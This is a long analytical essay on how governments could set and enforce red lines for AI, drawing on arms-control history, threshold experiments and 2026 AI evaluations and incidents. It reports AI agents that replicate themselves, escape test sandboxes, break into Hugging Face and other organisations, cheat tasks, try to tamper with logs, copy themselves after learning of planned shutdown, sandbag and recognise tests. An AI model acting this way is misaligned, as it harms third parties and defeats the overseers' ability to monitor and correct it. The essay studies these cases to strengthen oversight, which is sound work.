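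Obama planned air strikes, then asked Congress for approval after the British Parliament voted against taking part. Before Congress could decide, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the treaty that bans them and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. But in April 2017 a Syrian aircraft killed dozens of people with sarin in Khan Shaykhun, so Syria had either kept some or made more. President Trump ordered a missile strike on the aircraft's base within three days.

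The threat of force helped to remove far more chemical weapons than a few days of bombing could have destroyed, so critics are too harsh when they cite the episode, as they often do, as proof that a red line without a response is worthless. But governments improvised this result after hundreds of people had died, and Syria had faced few consequences for the smaller attacks earlier in the year. The Beijing scientists' terms "serious" and "substantially" leave room for small violations, as Obama's phrase "whole bunch" did.

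AI differs from this case in both detection and response. Doctors and bystanders could film the victims of a sarin attack, whereas a laboratory that trains a prohibited model in secret injures nobody at the time. Inspectors could also load 1,300 tonnes of chemicals onto ships, but a government that agreed to surrender a model could keep a copy on a few hard drives and start using it again without manufacturing anything.

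### The ban on blinding lasers

States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. In 1995 the US Army was developing a portable laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering another at arms fairs. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons. That October, governments adopted a protocol that prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the Pentagon cancelled its programme the same autumn.

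The negotiators needed a general forecast that armies would soon have these weapons, but they did not need to know who would use them first. They also defined permanent blindness precisely, as a seriously disabling loss of sight with no prospect of recovery, and set the limit at vision below 20/200, measured with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand twenty feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from two hundred.

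The protocol banning blinding laser weapons has no inspectors and sets no penalty. Since it took effect in 1998, no army is known to have used these weapons on a large scale, so nobody knows how quickly other states would detect a violation or what they would do about it.

The ban on blinding laser weapons may have held because it was well drafted and came early, but armies also gave up little by accepting it. They can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and disable a tank's sights, even if this happens to blind someone. They may also develop and keep the prohibited weapons, as long as they do not use them or transfer them to others. An AI developer usually loses more by giving up a dangerous capability. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software is also valuable to the people who fix them. The closest counterpart in AI is a narrow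 red line on use, such as the one against letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, a decision few generals want to hand over anyway.

### Soldiers as tripwires

The Syrian case showed how hard it is for a government to decide on a response after a red line is crossed. Cold War strategists thought they could settle the response in advance with a tripwire force, a unit stationed where an attacker would have to kill its soldiers. Schelling wrote that the few thousand American troops in West Berlin could not stop the Soviet army, but that their deaths would leave the United States no graceful way out of a war. Nobody writes down the response beforehand, because strategists expect public anger and national pride to compel it. A tripwire force does not help detect an invasion, since everyone would notice one.

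Dan Reiter and Paul Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that tripwire forces deter much. They define a tripwire force as one too small to change the local balance of power, and they compare three cases in which the size of the force differed. In March 1949, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim thought there were as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin turned him down. By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him it would be over within days.

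The United States did intervene, but the prospect of intervention had not prevented the attack, because Stalin expected the North to win before enough help could arrive. A small force does little to stop such an attempted fait accompli. In their third case, Belgium in 1914, Reiter and Poast argue that a large British force there could have deterred Germany by upsetting its timetable, but a small one would have made no difference because German generals already expected Britain to fight. They also discuss West Berlin, the standard example of success. Archives opened since the Cold War contain no sign that Soviet leaders planned to invade the city, so the garrison had no planned attack to deter.

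Three cases are a small sample, and the one about Belgium concerns a deployment that never happened. Between 1949 and 1950, the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb and the communists won the civil war in China, either of which could have made Stalin bolder. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the war.

Surveys have tested the other half of the theory, that the public would demand a response. In *The tripwire effect* (2023), Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward gave Americans hypothetical crises and varied the details to see what changed support for intervention. They concluded that the tripwire effect was, at best, far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume. An earlier version of their work, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), found that attacks on American troops raised support for escalation only modestly,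 and that the increase came more from a desire for revenge than from concern for the country's reputation.

The mere presence of troops does not seem to matter much more. Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018) reports a survey in which stationing American troops in the country under attack raised support for intervention by about 3 percentage points, whether there were a few thousand or tens of thousands. An alliance treaty raised support by about 5 points. Real American deaths might move people more than a survey question does, but Reiter and Poast describe attacks on two American destroyers in October 1941 that killed 126 Americans without causing a public outcry. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation.

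A government should therefore not count on public outrage to enforce an AI red line. If the deaths of soldiers produce so little pressure, a report that a foreign model has copied itself to another server will probably produce less. Reiter and Poast recommend forces large enough to slow an attacker, which for AI suggests investing in defences that work whether or not the rival believes any threats. A hospital that has patched its software is safer from a foreign model even if its government never retaliates. The comparison applies less well to a state's own developers, because a regulator that can suspend a licence does not have to convince anyone it would go to war.

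### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Nobody knows how capable AI must be to cause a catastrophe, so this threshold, unlike a border, has no known location. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that people find it much harder to hold back when they don't know where the threshold is.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to buy up to twenty chips, the first ten for 10 cents each and the rest for €1 each. All ten players received 5 cents for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15 from their final payment, which included another €20 that they could not spend on chips. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

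In some games, players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In others, they knew only that the threshold would be between 100 and 200 chips, and some groups faced both uncertainties. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had bought their chips.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. Of the 20 that did not, 16 bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it. Groups for which only the threshold was uncertain proposed a higher target than groups that knew it (an average of 166 chips instead of 152), but bought about half as many (77 instead of 151). Under the game's rules, each player would have ended with €30 if the group bought all 200 chips and €16 if it bought none.

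Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then examined how much uncertainty makes cooperation collapse. They report on 500 students, again with ten groups of ten in each version. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
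|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

A little arithmetic explains the drop between the second row and the third. Suppose a group is about to buy just enough chips to be safe whatever the threshold turns out to be, and one player considers holding back a €1 chip. She saves 95 cents, because she also gives up the 5 cents the chip would have paid her. If the range is ten chips wide, holding back one chip adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50, so she should buy it. If the range is twenty chips wide, the added risk is only 5 points and costs her 75 cents, so she does better by holding back. All ten players face the same choice. In general, cooperation can sustain itself only if

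width of the range ≤ loss ÷ net cost of a chip

which here is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

The uncertainty about AI is surely wider than a few per cent. States can still agree on an exact red line, such as a score on a standard test, and this would at least settle what counts as a crossing. But it would not by itself recreate the incentives of the groups that knew their threshold. Those players held to it because falling even one chip short would cost them €15. A laboratory that goes slightly past an agreed line will probably suffer no harm and may gain an advantage.

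Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that if crossing a climate threshold does not reliably bring its own penalty, other states have to impose one. They point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. For AI, this is a strong reason to attach a response to each red line in advance. It is also a reason to worry about detection, because states can punish only the crossings they know about.

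By the same formula, a larger loss makes cooperation possible under wider uncertainty. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would be about 158 chips, wider than any range the students faced. Governments that thought an AI catastrophe would be far worse than falling behind might therefore restrain themselves without knowing exactly where the danger began. However, the temptation to go further could also be far larger than 95 cents, and leaders disagree about the size of both the loss and the temptation.

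Better tests might help by narrowing the range, but they may come late. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. In their experiment, 240 people in Australia played a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of whatever they had left if the group's contributions fell below a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

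Of the groups that knew the threshold from the start, 90% contributed at least $120, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain throughout. A vague warning, which narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, raised the share to 40%, and a precise one, which narrowed it to between $108 and $132, raised it to 70%. With only ten groups of each kind, the improvement from the precise warning could be chance, although that warning did significantly increase contributions in the second half. Only two of the ten groups that received it reached the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, at a cost of just $22 a person.

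Hurlstone and colleagues also review two earlier findings that bear on AI. People cooperate better with an uncertain threshold than with none, so even a rough idea of where the danger lies may be useful. An intermediate target halfway through the game modestly improved a group's chances of reaching the final target, which gives some support to the early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice.

Students playing for a few euros are a poor stand-in for governments. The players were also equals who would all suffer the same loss, which is more like losing control of an AI system than facing a rival's cyberweapon. The most important difference may be that everyone in the Australian game learned after each round exactly what each of the others had paid, whereas a state that stops at an AI red line has no comparable information about what its rival is doing.

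## Tests of AI systems: can a crossing be measured?

Finding out whether a model has crossed a capability red line requires testing it, and the tests are far from exact. Researchers have worked extensively on tests for autonomous replication but still disagree about whether any model has crossed that line.

### "Replicate yourself"

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI models had crossed the red line on self-replication (Pan, Dai et al., 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). OpenAI and Google had recently tested some of the skills involved and rated their own best models at the lowest level of risk. The Fudan team tested the whole task with two weaker models, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team chose models that anyone can download. A copy built on one of OpenAI's closed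 models would depend on OpenAI's servers and would stop working if the company switched them off.

A language model by itself only produces text, so the team connected each one to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. They told each system to replicate itself on the machine it was running on, then left it alone. A trial succeeded if, at the end, a second system was running that could do everything the first could and did not depend on it. The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, the system shut down the program that ran its own model, which it had identified as a possible obstacle.

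The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, were in a folder on a machine powerful enough to run two copies. The system did not have to get them past a company's security or find another computer, and nobody was trying to stop it. A skeptic could reasonably argue that it had done little more than install some software when told to.

The team's next study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), dealt with part of this objection. The researchers tested 32 models. Each had to log in to a separate computing environment, move its files there and get the copy to answer requests. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list they supplied, so the system had to work out what was missing. They stopped trials of the larger models after two hours, to represent the time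 before a human supervisor noticed.

Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best succeeded in seven, so even Qwen2.5-72B did worse than in the easier version. One model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded in three.

The Fudan team argues that this is more than copy-and-paste, because the copy has to run and could go on to replicate itself. That seems right, since most of the models failed and the more capable ones tended to do better, which would be odd if the task were trivial. But the researchers supplied the login details, and both environments were on the same server in their laboratory. The experiment shows that a system can do the technical work once somebody has let it in, but it doesn't test whether the system could get in without help, which is what a security team would try to prevent.

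### Replication in parts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *RepliBench* in April 2025. It identifies four abilities a system would need to replicate outside a laboratory: obtaining its own weights, getting money or computing power, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping them running out of human control. Its 20 families of tasks test these abilities separately.

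The best of the seven models it tested was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 15 of the 20 families, the model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It met that standard on the hardest versions of only nine families. The standard is fairly generous, since a model that succeeds in just 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. That suits a system that can keep trying, but a system that would be caught after its first failure would need a much higher success rate. Every model failed the identity check, which resembled the ones banks use.

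AISI argued that a model that cannot do one of the necessary parts of replication probably cannot replicate, but it did not claim that a model that passed every part could. RepliBench is therefore more useful for showing that a model is still below the red line than for showing that it has crossed it.

By the end of 2025, the results were less reassuring. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers 11 of the 20 families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought the models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. A model with an independent 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models were also weakest at the later steps, setting up copies and keeping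 control of the machines.

A government could have set a tripwire at 50% on those 11 families, and it would have gone off by the summer of 2025, whether or not anyone had forecast the rise. A government waiting for a complete demonstration would have had nothing to respond to until May 2026.

### Breaking in first

The research group Palisade provided that demonstration in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The test combined the break-in and the copying. The AI agent received no password for the target machine. It had to find a security flaw, use it to take control, and install a working AI model along with its scaffold.

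Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, did this in 6% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did it in 81%. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 over seven months.

However, these closed models installed the weights of a Qwen model that the researchers gave them, because their own weights stay on company servers. The 81% therefore measures skill at setting up another model on a hacked machine. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied its own weights in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction at the start.

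The percentages also leave out runs where the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82, and counting those as failures would cut its success rate from 33% to 15%. Opus 4.6's rate would fall only to about 72%. Excluding refusals makes sense for a limit on ability, because a model that refuses may still have the skill. But refusals should count if the Beijing line covers a model together with its safeguards, as its human-approval exception might suggest. Refusals were not very dependable safeguards, though, as the Qwen models often refused one version of the request and accepted another.

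The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored its login details where few real websites would. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack, whereas an escaped system would have to find one that was both vulnerable and powerful enough to run a copy of it. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication on the open internet.

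If a system did get past it, there would be little time to react. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder, according to a security report the paper cites. A behaviour line on replication would therefore trip far too late in most company networks, so the tripwire has to be in the laboratory.

The results so far support quite different verdicts, depending on how much of the task a system has to complete.

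| What counts as replication | Who tested it | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a second copy on the same machine | Pan and colleagues, 2024 | 9 of 10 trials |
| Copying itself to a separate environment, with login details supplied | Pan and colleagues, 2025 | 7 of 10 trials |
| Breaking into a poorly defended machine and copying itself there | Air and colleagues, 2026 | 16 of 48 runs, excluding refusals |
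| Escaping a guarded laboratory with its weights, finding and paying for computers, and staying out of human control | AISI, in parts only | No complete test |

AI had crossed the line by May 2026 under the first three definitions, but nobody has shown that it has under the last. Grading models by level would avoid having to choose one definition. The benchmark *SOCK* (2025) does this on two scales. The eight models it covers succeeded in 26 of 40 model-task pairs, but none got above level 2 on either scale. States could require a safety case at one level and prohibit the next level, much as the Venice scientists proposed with their early-warning thresholds.

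These experiments all test whether a system can replicate when told to. There is less evidence on whether it would do so unprompted. The Fudan team describes cases in which a system working on another task learned that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself. AISI, using different models and situations, had seen no spontaneous attempts by December 2025.

As models improved at replication, companies gave it less weight in their own rules. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic once treated the ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. There may be good reasons for this, since the ability does no damage until a model uses it. But one would also expect a company that sets its own threshold to relax it as its models get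 close.

### A network that was supposed to hold

For the line on cyberattacks, the closest thing to a standard test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's ranges, which represented a small company with weak security. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

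AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. It had stronger security, and the designers did not plant a way in. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

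This is the clearest example so far of a test that works without foreknowledge. The range's builders were wrong about when a model would solve it, but they could still see that one had solved it.

It did not show them immediately. AISI had published a different evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, nine weeks earlier, so a government can have access to a model for some time before the relevant result appears. Two models now solve Zero Energy every time, so it also cannot measure how much better the next one is. If a harder range takes another five months to build, that delay alone would use up more than half of the eight-month margin in the earlier illustration.

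Nobody has estimated what the same attack would cost a real company, so it is unclear whether the two models have crossed the Beijing line. No human defenders were watching the test network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that some of the usual Windows protections were off and that a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

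The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI, however, calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". More computing power, better scaffolds or a human guide might have made the models more effective. Both warnings are reasonable, since the range was easier than many real networks in some respects and the test may not have shown the models' full ability.

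If states had already adopted Zero Energy as their standard test, GPT-6.2 Astra would have crossed the red line, at least with its safeguards off, as they were in this test. But states would need to replace the agreed range regularly, and each time they would have to agree again on how hard it should be.

### Novices in the laboratory

For the weapons line, measured uplift (the help AI gives people) has depended heavily on whether the test required written work or practical work.

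Frontier models help novices a lot with writing lab protocols. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for an experiment that recovers a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The best laboratory evidence shows much less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran with 153 novices between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models while the other had only the internet, and both attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual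 tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled a novice's chances, only about five more people would have finished. The Beijing line also covers help to experts, whom the trial did not include. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about the ones that solved Zero Energy. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more did better. More determined people might use the model more and do better anyway, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

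A laboratory trial of this kind takes months, and developers may release several models before the results are out. A tripwire for weapons will probably have to rely on quicker written tests, with occasional laboratory trials to check how inflated their results are.

### Who measures AI-led research

Self-improvement is harder to test from outside because the relevant work happens inside the laboratories. Anthropic has created an index of how much of its AI research and development its own model "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that the share was under 1% in February and 26% in August.

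Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models to rate the work, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. The rise is too steep for moderate errors in the ratings to explain, and METR's heavily redacted investigation provided some independent evidence on the company's pace. Other testers could repeat AISI's own tests of AI research skills, but the tasks are simpler than a laboratory's real work.

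The Beijing line has a human-approval exception, so even a perfect index would not show a crossing. Claude leads this work under human supervision, so the share could reach 100% without a violation. A government worried about recursive self-improvement would need to set its own limit on the index and have someone other than the developer calculate it.

### Why a failed test proves little

A model may fail a test because the testers did not bring out what it can do. Researchers call bringing out a model's abilities elicitation, and small amounts of it can matter. AISI once spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, without changing the model itself, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate while generating only about 13% as much text.

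The Fudan team suspects that OpenAI and Google found so little danger in models that ranked above the ones it tested because their elicitation was weak. The team could not confirm this because the companies had not published enough about their scaffolds. Its own scaffold used a common technique, prompting the model to plan three steps ahead and identify what was missing.

Testers also limit how much computing power a model may use. In one of AISI's studies, raising that limit changed which tasks models could do and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. The limit therefore affects both where a tripwire lies and when models seem likely to reach it. A government that used tests with a low limit to estimate how close models were to a tripwire could have less time than it thought.

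States can reduce the problem by writing the test conditions into the rule, for example two weeks of elicitation, a fixed amount of computing power and a version of the model with its safeguards off. Inspectors from two countries would then be more likely to reach the same verdict. They could still underestimate what the model can do, because a criminal or a foreign army may have more than two weeks.

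A model can also score low because it recognises the test. Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural evaluations, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. This was especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great independence. AISI once found that an AI agent in a sealed test environment could identify the institute by name, despite precautions. During RepliBench, some models refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and others reported finishing work they had never started.

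None of this has to be deliberate. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the more serious danger, and AISI has confirmed that models can do it subtly when told to. AISI tried to detect it with monitors that read a model's output and reasoning, and with probes that look for signs of sandbagging in its internal activity. The probes worked well on small models, but both methods lost accuracy on a larger model with a more complicated task. Monitors sometimes confuse accidental mistakes with intentional ones, and models make more accidental mistakes on hard tasks.

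By December 2025, AISI had found no model that sandbagged without being prompted to. This is only mild reassurance, because its detection methods are least reliable for capable models on hard tasks, which are the cases a red line is meant to cover.

Tests can also overstate a model's skill, because a model may get around a task instead of doing it. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. So someone should read the record of a run before a government halts a project over a test result.

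A sensible tripwire would treat successes and failures differently. A single success, confirmed by a check of the record, could be enough to trigger a pause, even if the model failed nine other attempts. A failure would clear the model only for a limited period, and the clearance would lapse if somebody developed a better scaffold. A mistaken pause does far less harm than a missed crossing, though developers will find this rule one-sided.

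### The five lines compared

Tests for power seeking and deception have to look at what a model does when it has an opportunity, so the results depend on how testers set up the situation. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to launch unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If undue power means access beyond what people have granted, this is a fairly direct test of it. For deception, Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that AISI described unprompted behaviour by agents in its cyber tests, but cautioned that the design of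 the tests had encouraged it.

| Beijing line | Best available test | Latest result | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Break-in and copying, by Air and colleagues | 33% for an open model copying itself; 81% for Opus 4.6 copying another model (May 2026) | Whether easy targets count, and whether an instruction to replicate counts as approval |
| Self-improvement (part of the same line) | Anthropic's index of research led by Claude | 26% (August 2026) | Whether a company can rate itself, and what share should trigger a response |
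| Power seeking | AISI's simulations of unauthorised attacks | 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Whether exceeding permission in a simulation amounts to seeking power |
| Weapons | Active Site's laboratory trial with 153 novices | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without (mid-2025 models) | How much help is "substantial", and how much newer models or trained users would change the result |
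| Cyberattacks | AISI's Zero Energy range | 12 of 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | Whether it would work against human defenders, and how large a loss is "serious" |
| Deception | AISI's sandbagging tests | Models can underperform when told to; detection gets worse on harder tasks (December 2025) | Whether any model does this consistently by itself, and whether testers would know |

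## What happened in 2026 when limits were reached

An evaluation shows what a model can do when testers ask it to. But in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations that nobody had meant them to attack. Neither company had predicted this, so their chance to respond in time depended on how quickly somebody noticed.

### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had restricted the test environment's internet access, and it had switched off some of the safeguards on its public models to see what the models could do at full strength. The agents got online anyway, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most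 of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It stopped the break-in, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. The break-in had begun on a Saturday. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a new arrangement will alert a responder to serious signs within minutes on any day of the week.

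OpenAI took longer to learn that its own agents were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity. They connected it with Hugging Face the next day, when they asked the company to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Ten days had passed since the break-in, but signs of trouble had appeared much earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission and agents leaving one another messages. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know the significance of what the team had seen. Their staff closed the openings they had found, and the company restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents were online again. OpenAI took 55 days from the first unauthorised connection on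 26 May to understand what its agents were doing.

One team at OpenAI therefore had important evidence in May, almost from the start. But this did not shorten the detection time, because the people who had to respond learned of it only in July.

Outsiders have examined only part of this story. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days between them at OpenAI's offices. They state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report marks. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period excludes the weeks in which the company missed the early signs, and the six days after the attack, when the agents were working their way into one of OpenAI's own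 research clusters. Most of what the public knows about the failure of detection therefore comes from OpenAI.

According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the investigators found that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. Inspectors would rely on logs to establish whether a system had crossed a behaviour line, so a developer has to store them where the system cannot reach them.

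### A one-hour tripwire

OpenAI has since built a tripwire for its own agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

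Work therefore stops by default, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, as the Beijing scientists wanted. The process should take about an hour, compared with 55 days in the summer. An hour is still long enough for a system as fast as those Air and colleagues tested to copy itself.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so a company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to monitor fewer of them. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it thought most dangerous and had left some other work with tools unmonitored, so its coverage depended on a forecast of where the danger would be.

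### Three organisations and a rival's disclosure

OpenAI's disclosure of an incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its past cybersecurity evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic found that three of its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations when they should have been attacking simulated ones.

Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the review started on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest happened in April, so it had gone undetected for between 85 and 114 days, depending on the exact date. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the review covered 141,006 test runs, of which six were affected, or about one in 23,500.

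Such rare events are easy to miss in routine checks, but Anthropic had kept the evidence and found it within a day or two of starting to look. Two of the three breached organisations had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

Anthropic's models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation. Some of OpenAI's agents were less mistaken about their situation, and one described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". This difference matters for fixing the models, but much less for a tripwire, which should trip whether a system entered a third party's network knowingly or by mistake.

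| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer understood it | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | An OpenAI team, in late May | 19–20 July | By 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
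| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic's review, 23–24 July | 24 July | The organisations on 27 July, the public on 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | 2 or 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September | By 25 September |

Reports differ on the date of the last incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while the Press Trust of India gave 20 September. OpenAI told the public within five days if the later date is right, but took up to 23 days if the earlier one is. These four incidents are only the best known, since NDTV also reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

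The companies told the public within days of understanding what had happened. Almost all of the delay was in finding out. A legal deadline for reporting does little to shorten that delay. California's law on frontier AI, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the period begins when they discover it, so a developer that does not look for incidents faces no deadline.

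### Did the agents cross the Beijing line?

The Beijing line covers autonomous cyberattacks that result in serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest. People had given OpenAI's agents a hacking test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's notice, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

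Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had to hire forensic specialists and replace many passwords and keys, but neither company has published an estimate of the cost. Anthropic's incidents have no published damage figure either. If the line requires a serious loss to have occurred, there is no good evidence that any of these systems crossed it.

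But the line, as the scientists worded it, limits what a system is able to do. By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. A human intruder with the same access could have deleted data or held it for ransom. The agents were looking for test answers, which is probably the main reason the damage was small. These models had therefore very likely crossed the line already.

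Governments would still have to set a numerical threshold for "serious". OpenAI defines the related term "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No cyberattack so far has come near a tripwire set at that level. NotPetya, the 2017 attack often described as the costliest in history, did about $10 billion of damage. If a regulator set the tripwire at a million dollars instead, the clean-up at Hugging Face might have been enough to trigger it.

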